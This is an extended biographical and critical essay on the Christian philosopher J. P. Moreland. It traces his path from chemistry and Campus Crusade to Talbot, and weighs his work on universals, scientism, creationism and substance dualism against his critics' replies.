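# J. P. Moreland: his path from chemistry and campus ministry to Christian philosophy of mind

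## How did a chemistry student become a philosopher?

James Porter Moreland (born 1948), who publishes as J. P. Moreland, is an American philosopher and theologian at Talbot School of Theology, the seminary of Biola University in California. Church readers mostly know him as a popular defender of Christianity, while philosophers read him for his long, technical defence of the view that human persons are immaterial souls, which few philosophers hold.

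Several terms recur in Moreland's work. Apologetics is the defence of Christian belief by argument and evidence. Naturalism is the view that the natural world studied by science is all there is. Scientism is the view that only science, above all the hard sciences, gives knowledge of reality. Physicalists hold that everything about a person, including conscious states, is physical. Property dualists hold that conscious states such as pain are not physical, though they belong to the brain. Substance dualists, including Moreland, hold that these states belong to an immaterial soul distinct from the body. Moreland and his co-author Brandon Rickabaugh described their version in the American Philosophical Association blog's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), writing that a person has a soul and a body, and could exist without the body but not without the soul.

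### From the laboratory to campus ministry

Moreland first trained in physical chemistry, earning a B.S. with honours from the University of Missouri in 1970. He also won a fellowship for doctoral work in nuclear chemistry at the University of Colorado. Biola University's faculty page lists his four degrees; the dates and the fellowship come from his curriculum vitae.

By then he had already changed direction. In his junior year, Campus Crusade for Christ (now Cru), an evangelical organisation that sends staff to universities to win students to Christianity, held a meeting at his fraternity house. Moreland had grown up in a liberal Methodist church and, as he told Biola University's Talbot magazine, had never heard anyone give factual reasons for faith. The talk presented a standard argument, usually called the trilemma: Jesus claimed to be divine, so he was lying, mad or telling the truth,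 and since the first two do not fit what we know of him, he was telling the truth. Critics usually answer that Jesus may never have made the claim, and that his followers may have made it for him later.

Moreland met with a Crusade staff member for about a month, read a book by the apologist Paul Little, and became a Christian in November 1968. In Apologetics 315's *J.P. Moreland Interview Transcript* (2013), he said he committed himself because he had come to think Christianity "highly likely" to be true. Moreland is the only witness to these events, but his two accounts, given about twelve years apart, agree.

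He gave up the fellowship and joined the Crusade staff in 1970. He still went to the University of Colorado, but as a campus missionary, and stayed two years before moving to the University of Vermont for three. He earned a Th.M., a master's degree in theology, from Dallas Theological Seminary in 1979. His thesis critiqued the assumptions behind the "New Quest" for the historical Jesus, a movement of twentieth-century scholars who tried to work out how much of the Gospels goes back to Jesus. That question is close to the weak point of the fraternity-house argument, since the trilemma works only if the Gospels reliably report Jesus's claims about himself.

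From 1979 to 1984 he worked for Crusade again, this time at its International School of Theology. During those years he also began to study philosophy formally. He earned an M.A. from the University of California, Riverside, in 1982 and a PhD from the University of Southern California (USC) in 1985.

Moreland served with Campus Crusade for two separate five-year periods, 1970 to 1975 and 1979 to 1984, with the Dallas years in between. He was a campus missionary only in the first period, and for much of the second he was also a graduate student in philosophy. Short biographies compress this history. Closer To Truth's *J.P. Moreland*, a contributor page for the television series, says he served "for 10 years", which sounds like one unbroken decade on campuses.

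### The questions he could not answer

Moreland has given several reasons for choosing philosophy over more theology or a return to science. The one he gave in the Apologetics 315 interview is practical. Once he began to share his faith, people asked him questions he could not answer, and when he looked for answers, the questions usually led back to philosophy. He knew nothing about it then, and joked in the interview that he had thought it was "psychology misspelled". He found that it dealt with knowledge, reality and value, and thought it could help him in his evangelism.

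On a Biola University podcast about his 2023 book, Moreland recalled that more and more people on campus were telling him he couldn't prove his claims scientifically. He thought they were assuming that the hard sciences are the only way to be sure of anything about reality, so nobody knows what those sciences can't prove. On that view, belief in God, the soul and life after death is like belief in fairies and leprechauns, harmless if it helps you but not something anyone could know to be true. This objection is harder for an evangelist to answer than plain disbelief. More evidence might persuade someone who thinks the case for Christianity is weak, but someone who thinks historical or philosophical evidence never amounts to knowledge has ruled out in advance the kind of case that persuaded Moreland in 1968. No experiment can settle whether such evidence amounts to knowledge, so the evangelist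 has to argue about what knowledge is, which is a philosophical question.

His third reason was that he thought professors were undermining the Christian faith. He told the Talbot magazine that he had come to think this while working with students, and that he needed more training to respond. He went to seminary first, then studied philosophy because he thought it would help him defend orthodox teaching. Eventually he decided that he ought to be a seminary professor himself.

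Moreland gave these accounts decades later, to Christian audiences, and his emphasis varies with the occasion. In the 2013 interview, which is mostly about his popular books, he does not mention science when explaining why he took up philosophy, but in the podcast about a book on the soul he puts scientism first. The reasons are compatible and may all be true. Mind Matters' *The Soul and Human Dignity* has much the same story, with sceptics' questions during the Crusade years leading to a doctorate, but the article summarises a conversation with Moreland, so it does not independently confirm his account.

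He also had to defend the choice to fellow believers. Some evangelicals distrust philosophy and can cite the New Testament letter to the Colossians, which warns against empty philosophy. Moreland replied in 2013 that a warning against spoiled meat is not a warning against meat. He holds that Christians need good philosophy to answer bad philosophy, and that apologetics is meant to help people with their questions more than to win arguments.

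### One redness or two?

Moreland wrote his doctoral dissertation on what a quality such as redness is, which seems odd given those motives, rather than on God, the soul or the limits of science. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists the title as *The Ontological Status of Qualities and Quality-Instances* (1985), though some older biographies give another.

Two apples can be exactly the same shade of red. Moreland is a realist about universals, which are properties that many things can share at once. He holds that the apples share one redness, which is wholly present in both. Trope nominalists hold that each apple has its own redness, called a trope, and that the two tropes match. On the version Moreland attacked, which he found in D. C. Williams and Keith Campbell, "redness" in general is just the set of all the red tropes that exactly resemble one another. More extreme nominalists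 deny that there are qualities at all. For them, to call an apple red is only to say that the word "red" is true of it, or that it belongs to the set of red things.

Four of the dissertation's six chapters argue against tropes, and the fourth ends with a regress argument. A third apple helps illustrate its usual form. Three separate rednesses make three matching pairs, and so three cases of exact resemblance. But those cases are also alike, since each is a case of the same relation. If the trope theorist explains their likeness by a further layer of resemblances, the same question arises about that layer, and so on without end. The realist stops at the first step by saying that the apples match because one and the same redness is in each. Trope theorists commonly reply that the regress is harmless because, once the rednesses exist, their resemblance follows and needs no further explanation.

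Moreland (1989) added a second consideration in the journal article *Was Husserl a Nominalist?*, which uses two red spots instead of apples. Each apple's redness has to make the apple like other red things, and it also has to be this redness and not that one. A trope is supposed to be simple, with nothing inside it, and Moreland did not see how one simple item could do both. He therefore analyzed the redness of a particular apple as a complex of at least three constituents: the universal redness, an "individuator" that makes this case distinct from every other, and a tie that joins the two.

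The drawback of Moreland's view is that it needs an individuator. He took this to be a "bare particular", something whose only role is to be this one and not another, and many philosophers find bare particulars at least as puzzling as what they explain. The regress argument is probably the stronger of his two, though it is convincing only to those who think resemblance needs explaining.

Moreland was strict about who counted as a realist. Nicholas Wolterstorff and Michael Loux hold that redness is a kind and that each apple's redness is a member of it, much as each lion is a member of the kind lion. In his dissertation, Moreland treated this view as an inadequate form of realism. Four years later, in the Husserl article, he classed it as a form of nominalism, because the kind stays outside its members and does not make them red.

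Moreland developed this work into two books. *Universals, qualities, and quality-instances* (1985), a 209-page volume from University Press of America, came out in the year of his doctorate and has the same subtitle as his dissertation, "A Defense of Realism". *Universals* (Moreland, 2001), written for students as well as specialists, covers more ground than the dissertation. In it he argues against extreme nominalism, then discusses tropes, then presents his own realism, and the last chapter is about what makes each particular thing distinct. In the chapter on tropes, *Moderate nominalism and properties*, the two red spots are still called Socrates and Plato, as they were in 1989.

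This bears only loosely on the campus objection. If redness is a single thing present in many places at once, then reality contains something very unlike a lump of matter, and the strictest kind of naturalism has a problem even without any argument about God. But realism about redness only leaves room for souls and gives no reason to believe in them. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, whose work on universals Moreland cites in the 1989 article, believed in universals and was a physicalist about the mind.

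### What Dallas Willard passed on

Moreland's supervisor at USC was Dallas Willard (1935–2013), whom many Christians know for his books on the spiritual life. Christianity Today reported that James Higginbotham, chairman of philosophy at USC, attributed Willard's standing among philosophers chiefly to his work on the realism of Edmund Husserl. Husserl was the German philosopher who founded phenomenology, the close description of experience as it appears to the person having it. In the tribute *The Importance of Dallas’s Work On Husserl*, Willard's USC colleague McCann placed him in the top rank of Husserl scholars. Willard supervised 31 dissertations at USC, according to *Celebrating the Professor of Lore*, and was director of the School of Philosophy from 1982 to 1985, the same years Moreland studied under him.

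After Willard died, Moreland wrote in *Reflections on Four Final Concerns of Dallas Willard* that Willard had taught him how to do metaphysics and how to draw distinctions where he had been blurring categories. He also learned direct realism from Willard, the view that people are aware of things themselves and not merely of their own ideas or interpretations of them. Willard was also a committed substance dualist and never tired of defending the soul.

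In one doctoral seminar, a student claimed that we create the colours of objects, so that a thing has no colour once we stop looking. Willard put a white cup on the table and told the student to look away while the others watched for the colour to go. It stayed white, which the student said was because other people were looking. Willard then had the members of the seminar take turns looking away, and Moreland recalled that the point was made after one or two had done so. However, someone was looking at the cup the whole time, so the demonstration counts against the idea that each viewer makes the colour, but not against the idea that there has to be some viewer.

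The most useful thing Moreland took from Willard was probably his account of knowledge. Willard refused to limit knowledge to empirical science, and he gave a central place to knowledge by acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a thing. In Moreland's example, a baby can see an apple without having the concept of an apple or the word for one. Willard thought people could be aware of numbers and of God in a similarly direct way. This gave Moreland a reply to the students who said that nothing is known unless science can prove it. A sceptic will still ask how anyone can tell awareness of God from a strong feeling of being aware of him.

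Moreland also studied Husserl under Willard. Scholars disagree about whether Husserl believed in universals, and in the 1989 article Moreland agreed with Willard that he did. Moreland admitted that the hardest argument against this reading starts from perception. We see the red of a particular apple with our eyes, but Husserl says we grasp redness in general by a special act of mind, which suggests that redness in general is not in the apple. Moreland answered with passages where Husserl locates a thing's essence in the thing itself, and he quoted Willard's reading of them.

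The debt is still visible in *The Substance of Consciousness*, his 2023 book on the soul, written with his former student Rickabaugh. Its third chapter begins with Husserl's account of parts and wholes, which the two told the Blog of the APA they apply throughout the book. Its basic distinction is between parts that can exist on their own, such as a table's leg, and parts that cannot, such as its colour. Willard had worked on the same theory, and his *The theory of wholes and parts and Husserl's explication of the possibility of knowledge* (2003) argued that it opened the way to a realist understanding of consciousness. Rickabaugh and Moreland also use Husserl's idea of "fulfilment" in discussing self-knowledge: someone first merely thinks of a thing, then meets it and finds it as they thought it. They draw on him again in their chapter on how we know what is possible. Rickabaugh may have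 brought some of this himself, but Moreland had met these themes at USC forty years earlier.

In *Tweaking Dallas Willard's ontology of the human person*, Moreland (2015) called his views "largely in keeping with my mentor", but wrote that he found Willard's account of the human person puzzling, hard to state precisely and in places apparently contradictory. He proposed an adjusted version, which he believed Willard would have accepted.

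## What has he taught and written at Biola?

Before Talbot, Moreland taught at Liberty University, the Virginia school founded by the television preacher Jerry Falwell. Liberty's school of religion named him its outstanding professor for 1988–89. The Independent Institute, a think tank where he sits on an advisory board, also lists undated visiting posts in philosophy at Towson State University and Western Maryland College. He moved to Talbot in about 1990 and told Biola University that he had wanted to teach there more than anywhere else. He has taught metaphysics, ethics and the philosophy of science, and now concentrates on the philosophy of mind.

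### The philosophy master's

Soon after arriving at Talbot, Moreland started its master's programme in philosophy with the ethicist Scott Rae. Biola University's *Talbots MA Philosophy Program Celebrates 20 Years* dates the start to 1992, while Rae's history, Biola University's *Three Decades of Minding the Faith*, implies 1993. The dean gave them three years to make the programme work. Rae writes that he and Moreland were alarmed by secularism in the universities and wanted to send Christian philosophers back into them. This required reading opposing views, so Moreland's students worked through naturalists such as Paul and Patricia Churchland.

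The founders aimed to place 100 graduates in good doctoral programmes within twenty years, according to *Masters of Philosophy*, a 2003 report in Christianity Today. By April 2003, close to 80 had earned doctorates or won places. Rae later reported that about 140 had entered doctoral programmes by 2012 and more than 200 by 2023, when roughly 75 graduates were teaching at secular universities and public community colleges. He doesn't say how many finished their doctorates. He estimates that about 40 per cent of graduates go on to a PhD. Many of the others go into school teaching, campus ministry or church work.

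Outsiders who knew the graduates mostly praised them. Alvin Plantinga, probably the best-known Christian philosopher in America, told Christianity Today that they had been among the very best doctoral students at Notre Dame. But Richard Swinburne of Oxford thought quality was bound to suffer, because the programme then had 110 students and six teachers, some part-time. Rae partly conceded the point in 2012, saying that enrolment had once reached 130, too many for the staff, and had since fallen to 80 or 90.

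Brandon Rickabaugh, who graduated from Talbot in 2013, is an example of what the founders hoped for. Ten years later, he and Moreland published their long academic defence of the soul.

### Books for sceptics and for churches

*Scaling the Secular City* (1987) is Moreland's general case for Christianity, written for educated readers who doubt it or have to answer people who do. He argues that the universe began to exist and so needs a cause, that design and the human mind also point to God, and that the New Testament is good historical evidence for the resurrection. In Biola University's *From the Dean Spring 2023* (2023), a member of the philosophy department recalls that a Cru leader recommended the book to him, and that two years later he was in Moreland's metaphysics class.

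*Does God Exist?* (1990) contains a debate between Moreland and the atheist philosopher Kai Nielsen, with essays by other philosophers. Moreland offered much the same evidence as in the earlier book. Nielsen mainly objected that the evidence hardly mattered. If God is a large, powerful person like Zeus, he argued, belief in God is false. If God is an infinite being beyond the world, nobody can say what the word "God" refers to, and calling him "the maker of the universe" doesn't help, since that phrase is just as obscure. A theist can reply that we understand "cause" and "universe" well enough to ask whether the universe had a cause. But Nielsen was right that the question of meaning comes first, because evidence can't support a claim that has no clear meaning.

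Moreland wrote *Philosophical Foundations for a Christian Worldview* (2003, revised 2017), a large textbook, with his Talbot colleague William Lane Craig. It covers the main branches of philosophy and argues that Christian belief is defensible in each, so Christians can treat that belief as a claim to knowledge about the world.

Moreland wrote two other books for the church. In *Love Your God with All Your Mind* (1997), he argues that evangelicals have withdrawn from the world of ideas and come to treat faith as separate from reason. He wants churches to train people to think, as part of ordinary discipleship. In *Kingdom Triangle* (2007), he adds that churches also need to work on forming character and to expect God to act through healing, prophecy and other supernatural gifts.

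In *Scientism and Secularism* (2018), Moreland returns to the objection he had met on campus in the 1970s. The view behind it, which he calls strong scientism, is that only science gives knowledge. He argues that this view refutes itself, because no experiment could show that it is true, so by its own standard nobody can know it. That argument doesn't refute what he calls weak scientism, the view that science gives by far the best knowledge but other fields give some. Against this view, Moreland says that science relies on things it cannot establish, such as the laws of logic, and so cannot be more certain than they are. That seems right about logic, but it doesn't show that theology settles its disputed questions as well as physics does.

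### Does science have to leave God out?

The same worry about scientism drew Moreland into the argument over evolution. In *A Response*, Moreland (1991) praised a book against Darwinism by the law professor Phillip Johnson. Like Johnson, he rejected the common compromise that science explains what happened and how, while theology explains who did it and why. Moreland thought this compromise encouraged scientism and left God no clear part in the process.

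He then edited *The Creation Hypothesis* (1994), a collection arguing for "theistic science", a term he took from Plantinga. On this view, Christians should draw on everything they have reason to believe, including theology, when they form and test scientific hypotheses. Moreland's version includes the claim that God has directly intervened in the world's development at various times, some before humans existed. This breaks with methodological naturalism, the rule that scientists should look only for natural causes when doing science.

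Moreland (1994), in *Scientific Creationism, Science, and Conceptual Problems*, argued that excluding theology from science on principle misrepresents how scientists work. He drew on the philosopher Larry Laudan's point that scientists deal with conceptual problems as well as observations. A theory has a conceptual problem when its ideas are unclear or conflict with well-supported ideas from outside science. For example, Newton's gravity acts at a distance, and some critics objected on philosophical grounds that a cause must be in contact with its effect. Moreland reasoned that if philosophy can count against a theory in physics, a theory in biology isn't unscientific merely because it includes theology. He added that philosophers have never agreed on a line between science and non-science, so nobody can exclude creationism by definition.

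He did not claim that any creationist theory was true, or even well supported. He also treated belief in a recent creation and a worldwide flood as optional for creationists, since some of them, including him, accept an old earth.

Many of his critics were fellow Christians. In his review *Special Creationism in Designer Clothing*, Van Till (1995), a physicist at Calvin College, objected that Moreland had passed over the obvious alternative that God gave matter, from the start, every capacity it would need to produce stars and living things, and then sustained it without stepping in to fill gaps. Van Till found this view in Augustine, whose advice Moreland quotes at the opening of the book. He also objected that Moreland rejected evolution partly on biblical grounds without naming a single biblical scholar, and that he accepted unbroken natural development in cosmology but not in biology.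 Van Till saw what science can't yet explain as a reason to do more research, not as evidence that God had intervened.

Moreland answered the last point in *The Creation Hypothesis*. He wrote that creationists expect certain gaps in the fossil record because of what they already believe about God, and can look for them. Predicting the gaps is better than explaining them away afterwards, but the prediction is weak if gaps can also come from missing fossils, and each new find may close one.

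Other scientists defended the rule as a description of their job. A molecular biologist who reviewed Moreland's 1989 book *Christianity and the Nature of Science* held that science aims to explain natural phenomena strictly by other natural phenomena. Moreland would say that this assumes what he was questioning. A better defence is that a rule may be a good working policy without being part of the definition of science. One can therefore hold both views attributed to the philosopher Ernan McMullin. Moreland cites him as agreeing that no definition of science excludes creationism, and *In Defense of Methodological Naturalism* lists him among the Christians who want scientists to keep to natural causes.

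So Moreland is probably right on the narrow point about definitions, but that does little to help his case. Laudan, whose account of science he used, thought creationists made testable claims that had failed their tests. Biologists overwhelmingly accept evolution. Christian scholars still disagree about methodological naturalism itself. Torrance, in *Should a Christian Adopt Methodological Naturalism*, criticises Christians who follow it, while Perry and Ritchie, in *Magnets, Magic, and Other Anomalies*, defend it and call the debate a red herring.

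Moreland has been a fellow of the Discovery Institute since 2000, according to Biola University. The institute, based in Seattle, is the main organisation promoting intelligent design, the view that some features of nature are best explained by an intelligent cause. In an essay in Reformed Perspective, he argues that Christians who keep revising their reading of the Bible to fit evolution teach people that science gives knowledge and theology gives only meaning.

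### "Over-committed" to the Bible

In a November 2007 talk to the Evangelical Theological Society, Moreland criticized his fellow evangelicals for drawing the boundaries of knowledge too narrowly. The society's members must affirm that God is a Trinity and that the Bible contains no errors. Christianity Today's *Postcard from San Diego* (2007) reported that more than 200 people packed the room, while most such sessions seemed to draw fewer than 50.

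In *How Evangelicals Became Over-Committed to the Bible and What can be Done*, Moreland said he was more convinced of inerrancy than ever. But he objected that many evangelicals treat the Bible as the *only* source of knowledge about God and morality, when Protestant tradition makes it the *final* authority over other sources. He gave the example of an archaeologist digging in a buried part of Jerusalem that the Old Testament describes. The archaeologist can learn things the Old Testament leaves out, because the site is real and the biblical description of it is partial.

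Moreland applied this to three subjects. He said evangelicals should argue from nature and from a moral law that everyone can know, as Catholics do. They should also accept what psychology discovers about the soul and what people learn about demons from dealing with them. Finally, they should expect God to guide them through dreams, impressions and prophecy, though never with the authority of Scripture. He blamed the problem more on history than on theology. He argued that between about 1880 and 1930, American universities came to treat science as the only source of knowledge and religion as private feeling, and evangelicals responded by retreating to the Bible.

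The radio host Frank Pastore replied within weeks in Crosswalk's *Who Is Rightly Committed to the Bible* (2007). He called Moreland's main point uncontroversial, since "no one denies" that there is knowledge outside the Bible. He objected to the wording, which seemed to him to accuse all evangelicals, and he suspected that Moreland's real interest was in miracles and exorcisms. Steve Hays argued in more detail, in Triablogue's *An open letter to J. P. Moreland* (2008), that Moreland had named almost nobody who held the view he was attacking. He added that Moreland had linked the theologians Abraham Kuyper and Carl Henry to evangelicals' neglect of political thought, though both had been political theorists as well as activists. Hays also asked what good it is for God to guide people through "impressions" too vague to pin down.

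Hays is right that the paper's evidence is thin, since it relies heavily on another scholar's summary of four thinkers and on a few quotations. But Pastore's claim that no one denies the point is too strong. In his own column, he quotes the pastor John MacArthur as saying, "The word of God is all we've got." MacArthur may only have meant that God has given no other revelation. But Moreland had quoted him saying that only Christians can do true psychology and that Scripture is the manual for work on the soul, which is close to the view that Hays thought almost nobody held.

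Ancient Evangelical Future's *What J. P. Moreland Really Said* (2007) largely agreed with him, but added that evangelicals had also lost the habit of reading the Bible with the wider church, past and present.

The best objection came from a reader on Kingdom Triangle Discussion, a site for Moreland's book that had posted a summary of the paper. Moreland relied on people with long experience of exorcism, and the reader asked how anyone else could check what they said. The comparison with archaeology fails here because other archaeologists can visit the site and dispute the findings, whereas very few people have the experience needed to test a claim about demons, and most of those who do share the beliefs in question. Moreland did call for more work on how such knowledge could be justified, and he has since done some himself, including a 2024 chapter on the foundations of charismatic religious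 experience.

### How much do the rankings mean?

Biola often cites a list of the 50 most influential living philosophers, on which Moreland appeared in 2016 and 2022. The list comes from The Best Schools, a website that ranks colleges for prospective students, and is weak evidence of what philosophers think of him. Biola also reports that another site, Academic Influence, ranked him 20th in the world among philosophers of religion and 33rd among metaphysicians. Biola has a reason to publicise these rankings, since its *Philosophy MA* page uses his reputation and Craig's to attract students.

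The figure of ninety-five books includes any that he "authored, edited, or contributed papers to", so a single chapter counts as much as a book he wrote alone. It also seems to be out of date. A biography on a Dallas Willard website gave the same number when he had been at Talbot for 25 years, or around 2015, and Biola was still using it in 2023, although he had published more by then. His more than 85 articles are a better guide. Some appeared in leading general journals such as *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, whose editors have no religious reason to favour him.

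In the 2003 report, Keith Parsons, an atheist philosopher who had argued with Moreland and Craig, called them top-notch apologists. He also rated them highly as philosophers, but a little below leading Christian philosophers such as Plantinga and Swinburne, because he saw logical gaps in their arguments for God. He found some of their replies intemperate. Paul Draper, an agnostic, praised the analytic skill of the Talbot staff but worried that they looked for arguments that would always support their faith. Their colleague David Horner answered that defending a view you have good reason to hold isn't biased, provided you deal honestly with the objections.

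Moreland is still at Talbot, and in 2026 Biola University listed him as Distinguished Professor of Philosophy. He also hosts a podcast with Stan Wallace, *Thinking Christianly*, which reached its 54th episode in October 2026, part of a series on knowledge. An earlier series, which ended in May, was about realism and nominalism, the subject of his 1985 dissertation. He now makes much broader claims about the subject. He and Wallace blame nominalism for confusion about art and ethics and call it the seedbed of critical theory. The dissertation's arguments about redness, even if sound, don't establish anything like that.

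## How does he argue that people are souls, and what do critics reply?

Brain damage can take away someone's memory, speech or concern for other people, and many philosophers conclude that the brain does what people once thought the soul did. Moreland's usual reply uses the example of mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another animal do it. On a Biola University podcast about his 2023 book, he said that people with damaged mirror neurons can't feel empathy. Physicalists can say that empathy is simply the firing of these cells. Property dualists can say that the firing causes a separate, non-physical feeling in the brain. Moreland says that the feeling belongs to the soul, which uses the brain as a tool. He compares the soul to a driver locked in a car, who can't get around town if the car breaks down but who isn't the car. On all three theories,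 damage to the cells removes empathy, so he holds that neuroscience can't show which theory is right.

Scientists still disagree about how much mirror neurons contribute to human empathy, but Moreland could make the same argument with any firm link between brain damage and mental loss. A bigger problem is that he went on to cite near-death experiences as strong evidence that people can function while their brains show no activity. If he is right, some observations do favour the soul, and the theories aren't equivalent. He could avoid this conflict by limiting his claim of equivalence to what neuroscientists ordinarily observe in patients. But near-death reports come from people who recovered, and it is hard to establish that the experience happened while the brain was inactive.

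Physicalists usually reply that when theories fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one that posits the fewest kinds of thing. Nancey Murphy, a Christian philosopher at Fuller Theological Seminary, makes this kind of argument. She grants that neuroscience can't disprove the soul. But scientists keep linking the brain to capacities that Christians once attributed to the soul, and she thinks this leaves nothing for the soul to explain.

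Moreland answers that the soul was never a hypothesis. In *Closing Arguments*, a Mind Matters News podcast interview, he said that dualism rests first on direct awareness and only then on argument. When he attends to himself, he finds a single subject that has experiences, lasts through time and lives in a body. On this view, simplicity is a reason not to add unseen causes, but it doesn't justify denying something we are aware of. This reply works only if introspection reveals such a subject. David Hume reported that when he looked inward, he found only particular perceptions, never a self that had them. Someone could also be aware of a self without knowing what it is made of, just as people knew water for thousands of years without knowing that it contained hydrogen.

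### Four books

Moreland's position has broadened over the years. In *Body and Soul* (2000), he and Scott Rae defended what they called Thomistic substance dualism, after the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. On their account, the soul thinks, but it also makes the body a human body and directs its growth, using DNA as one of its instruments. They argued that a human being with a soul is a person regardless of his or her current abilities, and they applied this view to abortion, reproductive technology and euthanasia.

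In *Consciousness and the Existence of God* (2008), Moreland argues for God's existence from property dualism, a weaker claim than that people are souls. He later edited *The Blackwell Companion to Substance Dualism* (2018) with Jonathan Loose and Angus Menuge. Before it came out, he told Biola University that it would set 19 leading materialists against 19 leading dualists and show that dualists weren't afraid to engage. Murphy wrote one of the materialist chapters.

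Moreland agreed when Rae called *The Substance of Consciousness* (2023) his "magnum opus". In the book, he and Rickabaugh defend "mere" substance dualism, a common core that dualists of several schools could accept. They told the Blog of the APA that, on this view, the soul possesses and unifies a person's mental life. Moreland's own view of living things is still close to Aquinas's. He calls it a version of hylomorphism, the doctrine that a living thing is matter organised by a form, which in a human being is the soul.

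### Can there be 45 per cent of a person?

Moreland often begins with this argument when he speaks to general audiences:

1. My brain and body can exist in part. If I lose 55 per cent of my brain, I have 45 per cent of a brain.
2. I can't exist in part. Nobody is 45 per cent of a person.
3. If I were my brain or my body, whatever is true of it would be true of me.
4. So I am not my brain or my body.

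The third premise is hard to deny, but the first two compare different kinds of things, because "45 per cent of a brain" is an amount of tissue and "person" isn't an amount of anything. A dog that loses a leg is still a whole dog, not nine-tenths of one. So a physicalist who thinks that people are living animals can agree that nobody is 45 per cent of a person. Moreland would deny that even the dog is purely physical, but then his argument depends on his theory of organisms rather than on something everyone can see about persons.

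There is also some evidence that minds can divide. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and in later tests each half could respond to things the other hadn't seen. Moreland mentioned these cases in the interview but put off discussing them.

He supported the argument with a medical claim that is wrong as he stated it. He said that people with Dandy-Walker syndrome have a tenth of a brain or less, in a thin layer around a sac of fluid, yet they marry, hold jobs and can do 75 or 80 per cent of what other people do. Dandy-Walker is a malformation of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, in which the middle of the cerebellum is small or missing and a fluid-filled space next to it is too large. It doesn't remove nine-tenths of the brain, and its effects range from mild to severe.

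Moreland was probably thinking of extreme hydrocephalus, which often accompanies Dandy-Walker and in which fluid presses the brain against the skull. Around 1980 the British paediatrician John Lorber described a student with a first-class mathematics degree whose scan seemed to show hardly any brain. In 2007 French doctors reported a similar scan of a married civil servant with an IQ of 75. These cases are real, but a scan of tissue squeezed that thin doesn't reliably show how much is left. Even if the figure of a tenth were right, a physicalist could say that this much brain was enough.

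### Could I exist without a body?

The modal argument, which goes back to Descartes, is about what is possible. This is a shortened form of the version in Moreland (2023), *The Modal Argument and a Rejoinder to Contingent Physicalism*:

1. Physical things are physical by nature. None of them could have existed as an immaterial thing.
2. I could exist even if nothing physical did.
3. So I am not a physical thing.
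4. I am either a physical thing or an immaterial substance.
5. So I am an immaterial substance.

The argument requires only that surviving death be possible, not that anyone actually does it. Moreland points out that people who don't believe near-death stories usually admit the stories could have been true, whereas nobody would listen to a report of square circles in Montana.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that I could exist if nothing physical did. Being able to imagine something doesn't make it possible. Someone who knows no chemistry, for example, can imagine water without hydrogen. If I am my body, I may be unable to exist without it, even if I can easily imagine doing so. So a physicalist seems to have no reason to accept the premise until she is convinced that she isn't her body.

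Trenton Merricks, a Christian who thinks that people are wholly physical, gives a different reply. In *A New Objection to A Priori Arguments for Dualism*, Merricks (1994) grants for the sake of argument that a person could exist without anything physical. He says a physicalist who comes to believe this should conclude that her body could have been immaterial, not that she has a soul. Bodies are physical by definition, but that doesn't mean the thing that is her body had to be physical. Similarly, the president belongs to the executive branch by definition, but Bill Clinton could have stayed out of politics. Merricks adds that physicalists have arguments that they are their bodies, while the claim that bodies are physical by nature rests only on intuition. He also thinks giving up the second claim would disturb fewer of their other beliefs than giving up the first.

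Moreland replies that his claim is about this particular thing, his body, and not about the definition of "body". He thinks we can grasp directly that it is physical by nature. He quotes Jaegwon Kim, a leading philosopher of mind who didn't believe in souls, but who thought it obvious that a material object couldn't exist without being material. Moreland also says that the intuitions favour dualists, since psychologists find that small children everywhere distinguish themselves from their bodies without being taught to. That may be a reason to doubt that we are our bodies. But if the intuition is strong enough to settle the question, the modal argument adds little.

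Andrew Bailey, another believer in God, describes in *You could be immaterial (or not)* how something physical could become immaterial. He imagines that God removes one atom from an amoeba and tells an angel to push and pull exactly as the atom would have. Over many months, God does the same with each remaining atom. The amoeba squirms as it always did, and it seems to be the same amoeba, since living things constantly exchange old matter for new. Yet it now consists entirely of spirits. Dualists can hardly object that a spirit couldn't push and pull as an atom does, because most of them think that souls move bodies.

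Moreland (2022), in *The modal argument and Bailey's contingent physicalism*, had already answered an earlier version about an organism called Bradley. He objected that Bailey treats an organism as a mere collection, and that a collection with different members is a different collection. He made the same point on the Biola University podcast, saying that if someone gradually replaces the pieces of a wooden podium with green plastic, it isn't, strictly speaking, the same podium. Bailey borrows a reply from Alvin Plantinga, who found it hard to believe that a haircut ends the existence of one human body and leaves another in its place.

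Moreland also objected that the first Bradley and the last have no ingredient in common, so nothing could make them the same thing. Bailey replies with a comparison to the rules of evidence, which don't require any one officer to keep the knife from the crime scene to the courtroom, as long as each one hands it on properly.

Moreland's third objection was more effective. Bailey had once defended the principle that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts, and a person made of angels would violate it. "He's got me here," Bailey wrote. The amoeba avoids the problem because it isn't conscious, and one amoeba is enough to refute a claim about all physical things. Moreland could defend a narrower claim, that the bodies of conscious beings are physical by nature. He could also question whether the amoeba ends up immaterial, since it would still have a size and a shape visible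 under a microscope, whatever its parts are.

### Does freedom need a soul?

Moreland's third argument starts from responsibility:

1. A purely physical thing does whatever the laws of physics and chemistry make it do.
2. If those laws fix what I do, I couldn't have done otherwise, and I am not responsible.
3. I am sometimes responsible for what I do.
4. So I am not a purely physical thing.

To illustrate, Moreland imagines a scientist who hides a chip in a sleeping man's brain. The next morning the scientist presses a key, and the man feels an irresistible desire to punch a passer-by and does so. Moreland says the scientist threw the punch and used the man as a tool, and that if physicalism were true, we would all be in the man's position.

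Most philosophers would agree that the man with the chip isn't free but reject the comparison. Compatibilists hold that people act freely when they act on their own reasons and desires, even if earlier causes fixed those too. In their view, the man isn't free because the scientist bypassed his reasoning, whereas someone who thinks over a vote and then raises her hand is acting on her own reasons. Moreland told Biola University that compatibilists merely change what "free" means, but his own definition is less popular among philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 59 per cent of the philosophers who answered favoured compatibilism, and about 19 per cent favoured libertarianism, Moreland's view that a free choice can't have causes that determine it.

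Physics may not fix everything, since on most interpretations of quantum theory some events happen by chance. Moreland suspects that hidden causes determine those events too. He adds that chance wouldn't make us responsible for our actions, because nobody is responsible for a random twitch. That is fair, but souls raise the same problem. If everything about my soul up to the moment of choice leaves it open whether I vote, it is hard to see why my voting isn't also a matter of luck. Moreland answers that the soul itself causes the choice, and that reasons influence the choice without determining it.

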